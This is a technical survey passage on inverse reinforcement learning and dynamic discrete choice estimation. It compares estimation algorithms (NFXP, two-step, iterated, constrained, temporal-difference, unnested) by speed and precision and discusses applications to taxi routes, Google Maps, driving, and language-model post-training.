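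Estimating the centroid takes fairly little data when the expert is deterministic, because seeing a state once reveals the expert's action there. If the expert visits 100 states and each appears in at least 10 per cent of histories, 77 histories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability, provided that each history has at least as many steps as the environment has states. For a softmax expert, the number of histories required also grows with the inverse of the smallest action probability and the inverse square of the permitted error. In the garage example, with histories of a year or more, the bound implies that about 530,000 histories are sufficient to estimate every entry of log π to within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. An ordinary standard-error calculation suggests that about 3,600 observations of new engines would be enough to estimate the log of the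 10 per cent replacement rate that closely. The bound is very conservative, and it limits the estimate's distance from the centroid, not from the manager's actual reward.

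## Timed comparisons of estimation algorithms

Even when an assumption singles out one reward function, a computer still has to find it. Most methods propose a candidate reward, work out how an expert with that reward would behave, compare the result with the record and try again. Working out the behaviour means solving the expert's whole decision problem, so the outer search over rewards has to solve this inner problem for every candidate. Solving it once takes a fraction of a second for a garage with one odometer reading per bus, but can take days for an expert who keeps track of several things at once. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to solve the inner problem faster, less often or not at all.

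### What one inner solution costs

The simplest way to solve the soft Bellman equation is the repeated substitution from the first section, known as successive approximation. In each step, the computer averages over every possible next state for each state and action, so with |S| states and |A| actions a step takes on the order of |A||S|² arithmetic operations. Each step multiplies the largest error by at most β. With β = 0.9, about 131 steps cut the error by a factor of a million, but with Rust's β = 0.9999 the same reduction can take about 138,000 steps.

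Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, usually needs only a few steps even when β is close to 1. Each step calculates the exact value of following the current policy forever and then improves the policy using those values. The calculation requires solving a system of linear equations, one per state, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations by standard methods.

If the state has three variables, each on a grid of 100 points, there are a million states. One solve then takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or about 12 days on a machine that performs 10¹² a second. Storing the table of transition probabilities for a single action takes about 8 terabytes. A fourth variable would multiply the number of states by 100 and the time for one solve by a million. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. With a million states, successive approximation is the faster method.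 With two actions, a step takes about 2 seconds, so 138,000 steps take a little over three days.

These figures assume that the expert could move from any state to any other in one period. Most real transitions are sparse, meaning that only a few next states are possible. If each of the three variables can move by at most one grid point, there are 27 possible next states instead of a million. A step of successive approximation then takes 54 million operations rather than two trillion, and all 138,000 steps would take under 10 seconds at the same speed. Sparsity can also shorten the linear solve, by an amount that depends on the pattern of possible moves.

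No algorithm can avoid the curse of dimensionality in every problem. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis for problems with continuous states and choices. Under the proof's bound, halving the permitted error in a problem with three state variables and one choice variable multiplies the minimum worst-case work by 2⁷, or 128. Problems with a few discrete actions may be easier. Rust proposed randomised methods for them in 1997, but researchers still debate how widely these apply.

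Choices depend only on differences in value, so an error that is the same in every state does not affect them. This offers a shortcut, because successive approximation is slowest at removing that kind of error. If every guess is 100 too high, every guess is still 100β too high after the next step. Newton's method, which is the same as policy iteration for this equation, removes a constant error in one step.

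### Nested, two-step and iterated estimation

Rust combined the two methods in the nested fixed point algorithm (NFXP), which he developed for Zurcher's buses:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the miles that buses add each month.
2. Guess the reward parameters, here the cost of replacing an engine and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess. Start with successive approximation and switch to Newton's method when the remaining error is nearly constant.
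4. Apply the softmax choice rule and calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that the guess assigns to the recorded choices.
5. Change the parameters in a direction that raises the likelihood, and go back to step 3 until it stops rising.

For the 1975 buses, the search ended at the estimates from the first section, which were about 10.1 units for a replacement and a rise in running costs of 1.70 dollars (about 0.0023 units) for every 5,000 miles. NFXP produces maximum likelihood estimates, so if the model is correct and the sample is large, no other standard estimator has smaller standard errors on the same data. To get this precision, NFXP has to repeat step 3 for every guess.

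Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator (1993) avoids the repetition by using the policy in the record. If the expert behaves optimally, the value of each state is simply the value of continuing to follow the recorded policy, so nobody has to compute an optimal policy for each guess. The method is fastest when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s,a):

1. Estimate the policy and the transition probabilities from the record.
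2. For each feature, calculate the discounted total to expect after each state and action if the expert then follows the recorded policy. Do the same for the future shocks, using −log π(a|s) as the average shock of a chosen action.
3. Write each choice value as the weighted sum of the feature totals plus the shock total, and find the weights θ that maximise the likelihood.

With K features, step 2 requires solving K + 1 linear systems, or only one if there is an anchor action. Step 3 requires solving none, no matter how many weights the search tries.

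In the garage with new and worn engines (replacement rates of 10 and 50 per cent, β = 0.9), let replacement be worth 0, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the unknown rewards for keeping a new and a worn engine. Step 2 then gives these log odds of keeping an engine rather than replacing it:

new engine: 0.404 θ₁ + 0.331 θ₂ + 0.244

worn engine: −0.596 θ₁ + 1.331 θ₂ + 0.244

The coefficient −0.596 is negative because keeping a worn engine delays the next new engine and the months of reward θ₁ that come with it. The recorded log odds are 2.20 and 0, so θ₁ ≈ 3.65 and θ₂ ≈ 1.45. These values match the flat-price reward from the anchor calculation.

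The faster method is somewhat less precise, because errors in the estimated policy enter the shock totals through a logarithm and make the weights vary more from sample to sample than NFXP's do. The time saving also depends on the reward being a weighted sum of features. If the reward is not linear in its parameters, the computer cannot prepare feature totals in advance and must solve a linear system again for every guess of the parameters. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) corrects the common belief that two-step estimators have no such inner loop.

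In some problems even the first linear system is unnecessary. Replacement always leads to a new engine, so if the manager replaces next month, she will have a new engine afterwards whatever she does now. Everything after next month cancels out of the comparison between her current choices, which is why the flat-price anchor gave the gap of 1.61 between V(new) and V(worn) directly from the record. Economists call this property finite dependence. Oğuz and Bray consider such exploitable structure common in problems with one state variable and rare in problems with several.

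Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) recovered the lost precision by repeating the two steps:

1. Estimate the reward parameters using the policy from the record.
2. Calculate the policy that these parameters imply, using the softmax choice rule.
3. Put this policy in place of the old one, recalculate the values and estimate the parameters again.
4. Stop when the parameters no longer change.

NFXP updates the policy many times for each change in the parameters, whereas the iterated method updates it once and then re-estimates the parameters. If the iterated method converges, it gives the same estimates as NFXP. Errors in the initial policy matter little in large samples, because the expert's policy is optimal and a small change in it hardly affects its value. Rawat and Rust rank the iterated method as faster than NFXP, and slower but more precise than the two-step estimator.

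Later refinements of the iterated method save less time. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) stops the inner solver before it fully converges. In simulations of firms that enter and leave a market, this cut run time by about 7 to 26 per cent compared with letting the same solver finish.

### Maximum causal entropy IRL as an algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues' method from 2010 also needs a full inner solution:

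1. Add up the discounted features in each recorded history and average the totals.
2. Guess the weights θ and solve the soft Bellman equation, which gives a policy.
3. Starting from the recorded initial states, calculate the feature totals that this policy would collect on average.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that the record contains more of than the policy predicts, lower the others, and go back to step 2.

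With step size α, the update in step 4 is

θ ← θ + α (observed feature totals − predicted feature totals)

If the record contains more months with a new engine kept than the current guess predicts, the algorithm raises the reward for keeping a new engine. The difference in brackets is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which it rises fastest. Maximum causal entropy IRL therefore maximises the same log-likelihood as NFXP and in principle has the same statistical precision. The inner solution takes just as long as in NFXP, and step 3 adds a second calculation over all the states.

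According to O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sanghvi and colleagues (2021) found that maximum causal entropy IRL, NFXP, and the two-step and iterated estimators performed about equally well with plentiful data. They also found that NFXP performed slightly better than the two-step and iterated methods when data were limited and feature totals were well approximated.

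O'Briant timed an older IRL algorithm, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 projection method, on grids of 25 cells. It also compares feature totals, but each new guess at the reward is the direction from the best mixture of the totals simulated so far to the expert's totals. O'Briant added the preference shocks of DDC models because the original method, in which the expert sometimes moves at random, did not fully identify the rewards. The adapted version solved up to 20 times fewer decision problems than NFXP and ran up to 27 times faster, with slightly lower accuracy. Most of the time saved seems to come from solving fewer problems, though each problem is very small, with only 25 states.

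### The dispute over constrained optimisation

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, claimed a much larger speed-up. They removed the inner loop by treating the value of every state as an unknown, alongside the reward parameters. The Bellman equation becomes a set of constraints, one per state, and a general-purpose optimiser maximises the likelihood subject to them. The values need to satisfy the equation only at the end of the search. Su and Judd showed that this approach gives the same estimates as NFXP, and in their simulations of Zurcher's problem it was up to three orders of magnitude faster.

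The comparison was unfair to NFXP because Su and Judd had timed a version that used only successive approximation, as Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) pointed out in a comment also titled *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*. With β = 0.995, that version needed nearly 750,000 steps per estimation on average. Rust's original combination needed about 145 steps of successive approximation and 55 of Newton's method.

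Iskhakov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the combined method. They used 175 mileage points and 250 simulated samples of 6,000 monthly observations, with five starting points per sample. They ran it on one core of a MacBook Pro with a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. For discount factors from 0.975 to 0.9999, average run times were 0.066 to 0.078 seconds for NFXP and 0.054 to 0.080 seconds for constrained optimisation. NFXP converged in all 7,500 runs and constrained optimisation in 7,416, and both recovered the true parameters when they converged.

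The running times of the two methods diverged on larger samples. The lines that Iskhakov and colleagues fitted to their timings imply about 1.2 seconds for NFXP and 16 seconds for constrained optimisation with a million observations, although the timings for constrained optimisation varied a good deal from run to run. NFXP solves the decision problem without using the choice data, then uses the solution to calculate the likelihood. Constrained optimisation does both at once, so it must go through the whole dataset repeatedly to calculate derivatives with respect to all 175 state values as well as the reward parameters.

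Rust, who wrote the comment with four co-authors, had an obvious interest in the result. But the comment, which *Econometrica* published in 2016, combined papers that two teams had submitted independently, and it used Su and Judd's own code for their method. Rust and his co-authors also wrote that constrained optimisation was much easier to program, and they did not claim that the timings would carry over to other models. Without exact second derivatives, the code for the constrained method took about 100 times longer to run. Differences in implementation can therefore be as large as the speed-ups that researchers report, so a ratio of run times is weak evidence about two algorithms unless both are implemented well.

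### Estimation from recorded transitions

The two-step estimator still needs the transition probabilities and a linear system with one equation per state. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, proposed a way around both. They start from the equation that each feature total R must satisfy:

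R(s,a) = f(s,a) + β E[R(s′,a′)]

The usual approach is to estimate the transition probabilities and calculate the expectation from them. Temporal-difference estimation, a technique from reinforcement learning, instead uses the recorded next state s′ and action a′. One such pair is a noisy substitute for the expectation, but the noise averages out over many observations.

To avoid storing a separate total for every state, the researcher approximates R(s,a) by a weighted sum of chosen functions ρ(s,a), for example powers of mileage. The weights φ solve

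Σ ρ(s,a) [ f(s,a) + β ρ(s′,a′)·φ − ρ(s,a)·φ ] = 0

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. With 50 functions, this is a system of 50 equations for each feature, whether the problem has a thousand states or a million. Building it from a million observations takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, compared with 10¹⁸ operations for the dense solve in the earlier example. The last step is the same as Hotz and Miller's: put the totals into the softmax rule and maximise the likelihood.

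The gain in speed depends on choosing suitable functions. If no weighted sum of them comes close to the true totals, the estimates will be biased however much data there is. Adusumilli and Eckardt also adjust the likelihood equations so that small errors in the totals have little effect on the reward parameters. Their other estimator, approximate value iteration, replaces the linear system with a sequence of prediction problems. A researcher can solve these with flexible machine-learning methods, so this estimator suits states with many variables and rewards that are not weighted sums, but it takes more computing.

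Rawat and Rust report that when the form of the transition probabilities is known, NFXP and the iterated estimator are more precise than methods that avoid a transition model, because they use that knowledge. As the transition model becomes richer, their advantage shrinks and eventually reverses. Anyone who estimates without a transition model must still specify the new dynamics to predict choices under them.

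Two other methods show how much the speed gains depend on the problem. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) extends two-step estimation to people who choose both an option and an amount. It estimated a life-cycle model in about 3 minutes in R, while a leading alternative took about 8 minutes to compute a single value function. Estimation with that alternative requires hundreds of value functions or more, so the paper extrapolates a speed-up of at least 200 times. *Faster estimation of dynamic discrete choice models using index invertibility* (2023) starts from a quickly computed preliminary estimate and improves it with a few Newton-type steps. For a sample size of 500, this cut one estimation from over 15 hours to about 35 minutes. In the simulations, the gap between the faster and slower estimates appeared to shrink faster than sampling error as the sample grew.

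### Unnesting the Bellman equation

Oğuz and Bray keep the transition probabilities but rearrange the calculation so that the linear systems no longer contain the reward. The value of a policy is a sum over states of the average payoff in each state times how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. In this sum, only the payoffs depend on the reward parameters.

If the manager starts with a worn engine and follows her recorded policy, she spends about 3.31 discounted months with a new engine and 6.69 with a worn one. With the flat-price reward, her average monthly payoff, including shocks, is about 3.61 with a new engine and 1.42 with a worn one, so the starting state is worth about 21.4. With the trade-in reward, the payoffs are 5.23 and 0.32, and the state is worth about 19.4. Both values match those from the anchor calculation. Evaluating the second reward took only two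 multiplications and an addition because the discounted months were already known.

A problem with thousands of states would need a separate set of visits for each starting state. Oğuz and Bray avoid this by combining the equations before solving them:

1. Estimate the policy and the transition probabilities from the record.
2. For each state and action, write down the gap between the recorded log odds and the difference in choice values that a reward would imply.
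3. Form random weighted sums of these gaps, slightly more of them than there are reward parameters.
4. Solve one linear system for each sum to find the discounted visits it requires.
5. Search for the reward parameters that bring the sums as close to zero as possible.

The computer carries out step 4 once and can solve all the systems at the same time. Step 5 doesn't require solving any more systems, even when the reward is a neural network. Random weights discard some information, so Oğuz and Bray offer a second version that uses the first estimates to calculate better weights. In large samples, this version is as precise as any estimator that estimates the transition probabilities beforehand.

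| Method | What the computer solves repeatedly | Must transitions be estimated? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | The soft Bellman equation, for every trial reward | Yes | Inner solutions |
| Constrained optimisation | One large optimisation over rewards and state values | Yes | Memory and repeated passes through the data |
| Two-step | Nothing for linear rewards, otherwise a linear system for every trial reward | Yes | Initial linear systems and some loss of precision |
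| Iterated two-step | A policy update and a new estimate in every round | Yes | Linear systems in every round |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | The soft Bellman equation and predicted feature totals, for every trial reward | Yes, unless known | Inner solutions |
| Temporal-difference | Nothing in the linear version, prediction problems in the other | No | Approximation error |
| Unnested | Nothing after the initial linear systems | Yes | Slightly more linear systems than reward parameters |

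To time the method, Oğuz and Bray simulated 1,073,679 daily decisions by a grocery store manager who chooses among four order sizes. A neural network with 85 to 93 parameters represented the unknown cost of holding stock. Each run used one core of an Intel Xeon processor and was limited to seven days.

In one set of runs with 5,400 states, the unnested estimator took 872 seconds to solve the linear systems and then about 20 seconds per search. NFXP averaged about five days per search, and so did the two-step estimator, which loses its main advantage because the reward is not linear. A version of the two-step estimator that solves only for differences in value took a little over three days. For one search, the unnested estimator was about 490 times faster than NFXP. Searches that start from different guesses can end at different answers, so Oğuz and Bray recommend at least 21 starts. The unnested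 estimator needs to solve the linear systems only once for all of them, so with 21 starts it is about 7,000 times faster than NFXP in this case.

Across all their settings, the speed advantage over NFXP ranged from 435 to 7,575 times with one start and from 861 to 13,234 times with 21 starts. Rawat and Rust describe the advantage as up to three orders of magnitude, which is lower than the largest ratios. The ratios may understate the gap, because the average for NFXP counts unfinished runs as seven days. With 5,400 states, 62 per cent of the NFXP runs and 60 per cent of the two-step runs hit the time limit, compared with 13 per cent for the version that uses only differences. Every unnested run finished. Oğuz and Bray had also sped up the competing methods with their own visit-counting technique, so these were not weak versions like the one in the earlier dispute.

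The best runs had similar accuracy. In the larger problem, the best unnested estimate explained 97.7 per cent of the variation in the true holding cost, compared with 95.4 per cent for NFXP and 97.4 per cent for the two-step estimator. In the smaller problem, with 540 states, the unnested estimator reached 97.3 per cent and NFXP 98.2 per cent. Constrained optimisation, tried only on the smaller problem, reached 57.8 per cent. Oğuz and Bray picked these best runs by comparing them with the true cost, which is unknown in real applications. Typical runs were much worse. In the smaller problem, 66 per cent of the unnested estimates and 49 per cent of the NFXP estimates had larger errors than the best result from constrained optimisation. A single search with the unnested method is therefore much faster but somewhat less reliable, so some of the time saved has to be used for more searches.

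The gain should also be much smaller when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because Hotz and Miller's estimator then has to solve only one linear system per feature and one for the shocks.

Oğuz and Bray applied the method to a real record of the same length, from 67 stores of a Shanghai retailer that sold 38 laundry detergents. The model has six state variables and 54,000 states. Solving the linear systems took about three and a half hours, and 1,000 searches averaged 1.4 minutes each, so the whole estimation amounted to about 27 hours of computing on one core. Of these searches, 383 ended within 0.5 per cent of the best fit. The holding-cost curves from those 383 differed somewhat, but all showed that the cost depends strongly on demand at the store and hardly at all on how much other detergent is in stock.

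## Large records of routes, driving and written answers

The store managers in Shanghai ordered detergent without knowing how much their customers would buy, so Oğuz and Bray had to estimate the probability of each possible next state before they could infer a reward. In records of routes, a map shows which street follows each turn, so the transition probabilities are all zeros and ones, and the reward is the main unknown. Written text is also deterministic, because adding a given word to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence. Traffic is less predictable, but researchers can at least simulate how a car responds to its controls.

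These settings also provide far more data than a bus depot does. Researchers can infer a reward from part of the record, hold out the rest, and check how well the reward predicts the held-out decisions.

### Pittsburgh taxis

A route model treats each road segment as a state and each permitted turn as an action. Every segment costs the driver something, so the rewards are negative, and the trip ends at the destination, where V = 0. Because trips end, researchers can set β to 1. The softmax choice rule and the soft Bellman equation then give

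log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When the log probabilities of the steps along a route are added up, the values of all the intermediate segments cancel. The log probability of the route is therefore its total reward minus V(origin), so the difference in log probability between two routes with the same endpoints equals the difference in their total rewards.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied this model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS receivers recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, which counted the miles on each kind of road and the turns of each kind. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers used a fifth of the rest to estimate the weights and held out 7,403 trips.

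Given the start and end of a held-out trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.79 per cent of its distance with the actual route on average. This is a share of road distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly. Only 52.98 per cent of the predicted routes matched the actual one over at least 90 per cent of the distance. Predicting the fastest route, with travel times based on the speed of each road, scored 72.38 per cent and 43.12 per cent on the same two measures. Much of what taxi drivers do is therefore predictable without inferring their preferences, and the inferred reward added about 6 percentage points on the first measure and 10 on the second.

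Ziebart and colleagues also compared their model with two older ways of inferring a reward. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the recorded route better than every alternative by a clear margin, which is difficult when drivers are inconsistent. It matched 46.56 per cent of the routes by the 90 per cent standard. The choice rule of Bayesian IRL applies the softmax to the value of the best route after each turn. The lowest-cost route under the costs inferred with this rule met the standard in 50.75 per cent of cases.

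Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL differ in how they treat forks. If a driver has three equally good routes and two of them share their first street, Bayesian IRL makes the two first turns equally likely, because the best route after each is equally good. The separate route therefore gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy IRL, the shared street is worth log 2 more because it leaves two good routes open, so each route gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a flaw, since routes with the same reward should be equally likely. Whether drivers choose equally good routes equally often is an empirical question, and an advantage of 2 percentage points is modest.

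### A reward for every road in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem on a much larger scale, using a worldwide graph with about 200 million states. The data came from two weeks of trips by people using navigation mode in Google Maps, with 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments.

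Their largest reward function has two parts. The first is a neural network with 144,000 parameters that calculates a reward from features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The second is a separate correction for every edge of the graph (every permitted move from one segment to the next), which brings the total to 360 million parameters. Training penalises the size of the corrections, so most of them stay near zero unless changing them improves the fit to the recorded trips.

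This kind of reward function suits navigation because it works for any destination. With S segments and A possible turns at each, a table of rewards has about S × A entries, whereas a table of policies for every destination has about S² × A. Google can calculate the reward of every edge once, store the results and run an ordinary route search whenever someone asks for directions.

Training is much harder, because each trip has its own destination and therefore its own planning problem. Barnes and colleagues first divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel. They then compressed the maps, merging segments that offer only one way on and splitting junctions with unusually many exits, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. Finally, they limited how far ahead the model plans in detail. Their method, receding horizon inverse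 planning (RHIP), uses a horizon of H moves:

1. For the current reward, find the best route from every segment to the destination with a standard shortest-path search.
2. Starting from the values of these routes, apply the soft Bellman equation H times and calculate the softmax policy.
3. From each segment of a recorded trip, simulate H moves with this policy, then follow the best route to the destination.
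4. Repeat the simulation with the driver's actual turn as the first move.
5. Raise the reward of moves that are more common in step 4 than in step 3, and lower the reward of those that are less common.

The older methods correspond to different values of the horizon, H. With H = 0, the method considers only the best route and becomes a form of maximum margin planning. With H = 1, it becomes Bayesian IRL and gives the three routes in the fork example probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. With H = 2, each of those routes already gets a third. As H grows without limit, the method becomes maximum entropy IRL.

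A short horizon also avoids a problem that appears when β = 1. Maximum entropy IRL sums the weights of all possible routes, including those that loop. Suppose every junction has three exits and every segment has a reward of −1. Each extra segment triples the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The total weight of routes of a given length therefore grows by about 10 per cent with each added segment, and the sum over all lengths diverges. With a reward of −1.2 per segment, that weight shrinks by about 10 per cent and the sum converges. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in the training error when rewards came close to zero, and they proved that methods with a finite horizon do not have this problem.

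In their tests, a horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. Training the final worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the horizon works because people plan the next few streets carefully and the rest of the trip roughly, but the difference in accuracy is too small to be much evidence of how people plan. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the best route matched the driver's route exactly in 45.5 per cent of car trips under RHIP and 45.2 per cent under maximum entropy IRL.

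Because worldwide training takes a lot of computation, Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of held-out trips whose route each method predicted exactly.

| Method | Cars, weighted-sum reward | Cars, best reward model | Two-wheelers, weighted-sum reward | Two-wheelers, best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | – | 45.1 | – |
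| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | – | 44.8 | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 55.6 |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice among the last three methods. Under maximum entropy IRL, the richer reward raises the match rate for cars by 4.9 percentage points. Nearly all of this gain comes from the corrections to individual edges, and the neural network on its own adds only 0.2 points. RHIP beats the next-best method by 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call these gains statistically significant and consider their p-values conservative, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, so neither passes the usual 5 per cent test. Maximum entropy IRL did better than Bayesian IRL in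 Pittsburgh, but here the two are about equal for cars and Bayesian IRL is slightly ahead for two-wheelers.

### What the 16 to 24 per cent measures

Barnes and colleagues report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality". Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that this is the relative increase in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8 per cent with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent with the inferred reward, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16 per cent of the starting figure. The 24 per cent is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers. Barnes calls both figures global, but the 2024 paper says that worldwide data were unavailable for two-wheelers, and its figure for them comes from the nine metropolitan areas. In those areas, the hand-tuned penalties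 also predicted two-wheeler trips slightly less well than the fastest route did.

Exact match is a strict measure, since a route that differs by one side street in a hundred segments counts as a failure. A more lenient measure divides the number of segments that two routes share by the number that appear in either. For cars worldwide, this overlap rose from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent. The inferred reward therefore seems to turn many nearly correct routes into exact matches, which is useful to drivers but a smaller improvement than the headline figure suggests.

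Neither measure shows whether the suggested routes were faster, safer or more pleasant. Barnes mentions live experiments with Google Maps users but gives no figures for them. People in navigation mode see a suggested route on the screen, and some presumably follow it even when they would otherwise have chosen a different one. The recorded trips therefore probably reflect Google's earlier suggestions as well as the drivers' preferences. This would tend to favour the older system in the comparison, so the improvement may be larger among people who choose their own routes.

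The largest corrections to the learned reward often have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is almost never closed, and the app sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. Drivers kept using the gated road, so training gave it a large positive correction. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable when flexible posts blocked it, and training gave that segment a large negative correction. Both corrections improve the directions by changing the reward to make up for the map's errors about where people could drive.

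Corrections of this kind are also tied to particular roads, so they can't help in a city that the training data did not cover or on a road built after the data was collected. Even when Barnes and colleagues applied reward models from one of five cities to another, accuracy fell by as much as 9.1 per cent, although some pairs of cities were nearly interchangeable. This might mean that preferences differ between cities, as they suggest, or that the same features describe different roads in different places, since a "residential street" in Barcelona may have little in common with one in Syracuse, New York.

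### Shanghai taxis and new destinations

A reward that works for any destination should predict trips to places absent from the training data. Zhao and Liang (2022) tested this in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, using 24,470 taxi trips on 712 road links in Shanghai. They left out trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80 per cent of those followed the shortest path.

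Adversarial IRL trains two neural networks against each other. One generates trips, and the other learns to distinguish them from real trips by computing a score that contains the reward. The method avoids solving the soft Bellman equation, but it has to simulate very many trips. The simulations don't require real drivers because the map determines where each turn leads.

On new destinations, adversarial IRL predicted routes better than the conventional models, even with 100 training trips. Behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning that trains a network to predict each turn separately, did much worse than the other methods with 100 or 1,000 trips, but with 10,000 it did about as well as adversarial IRL. This is direct evidence for Ng and Russell's claim that a reward generalises better than a copied policy when data are scarce, though the advantage largely disappears when data are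 plentiful.

The comparison with econometric models is less clear. The closest competitor was the recursive logit, a DDC model of route choice that Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues introduced in 2013. Zhao and Liang's method used features that describe the rest of the trip, such as the shortest distance to the destination and the number of turns still to come. The recursive logit used only features of the current link and turn, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. Its lower accuracy may therefore be due to the simpler reward rather than the estimation method. With 10,000 trips, the recursive logit took about 4 minutes to estimate, while adversarial IRL took about 5 hours, plus another hour to prepare the features.

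The features that describe the rest of the trip also make the inferred reward harder to interpret. Distance to the destination was by far the most important feature, and the method performed much worse without such features. But when a driver is still 5 kilometres away, driving those 5 kilometres affects the rewards on later links, so a DDC model counts it in the state value V, not in the current link's reward. The Shanghai reward seems to mix the two. This does no harm when the aim is to predict trips on the same roads, and Rawat and Rust attribute the study's success partly to that limited aim. It would matter to a planner who wanted to know how much drivers dislike a particular kind of road.

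### Driving among other people

Besides choosing a route, a driver controls the car's position, speed and steering angle. These vary continuously, so nobody can list every possible path through the next few seconds of traffic and add up the paths' weights. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a method that generates a sample of plausible trajectories instead. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested it on real traffic data, both for cars driving on their own and for cars interacting with others.

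In sampling methods of this kind, the recorded trajectory competes only with the sampled ones. Suppose that a driver's actual lane change has a total reward of −1 and that the sample contains two alternatives with rewards of −2 and −3. The recorded lane change then has a probability of

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.67

If the sample had missed the better alternative, the probability would be 0.88. The current reward would then seem to explain the lane change well, so the algorithm would adjust it less. The inferred reward therefore depends on which alternatives the researchers included, a problem that route models with a complete map do not have.

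A second difficulty is that other drivers react to what a car does. If the inferred reward leads a simulated car to brake earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind should brake too. A simulator that replays the recorded traffic will not show this, and one that models the other drivers must predict their reactions accurately. The transition probabilities are again unknown, although a researcher can choose how much of the traffic to simulate.

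Rawat and Rust cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that driving rewards generalise. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that rewards inferred by IRL guided a driving policy well in situations absent from its training, and across different drivers. Rawat and Rust give no figures for this result, so it is hard to tell how much the driving deteriorated in new situations or whether a policy trained to imitate the drivers would have done worse.

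In a related study by Lu and colleagues (2023), a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning had 38 per cent fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This supports giving a self-driving car a reward to optimise as well as driving to copy, but it doesn't test whether a reward inferred from driving logs is the one that people actually have. Results from Remonda and colleagues (2021) suggest caution, because their racing agents, which were rewarded for fast laps, were as fast as human drivers but controlled the car quite differently. Anyone who judged the reward by lap times alone would have thought that it described the human drivers well.

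### Written answers as sequences of choices

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision problem. The state is the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. If the text so far is "The colour of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is certain to be "The colour of the sky is". The reward is missing, because no rule determines how good an answer is in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won.

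In most offline problems, nobody knows what would have happened after an action that the expert did not take. With text, researchers can generate as many alternative answers as they like and know exactly which states those answers pass through, so a fixed collection of human answers is more useful than a hospital's records of equal size. They still don't know what the human author would have thought of the alternatives.

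Generating alternatives also helps with a weakness of behavioural cloning. A model that learns only to predict the next token is trained only on human text. When it writes on its own, an early mistake can lead to a kind of text that no human wrote, which makes its later predictions worse. A reward function can score whole answers the model has written, including those that start badly.

The equation for routes also applies to answers. If β = 1 and people choose their words by the softmax rule, the log probability of a complete answer is its total reward minus a constant that depends only on the question. If 60 per cent of people give one answer, 30 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third, the first answer has a total reward 0.69 higher than the second and 1.79 higher than the third. Unlimited demonstrations would identify these differences without an anchor action, but not how each total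 is divided among the words. A reward of 2 for the last word leads to the same choices as a reward of 1 for each of the last two words, as long as every complete answer keeps the same total.

(A discount factor below 1 would change the problem. Sun and van der Schaar point out that with β = 1 a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300, while a lower β favours the shorter answer.)

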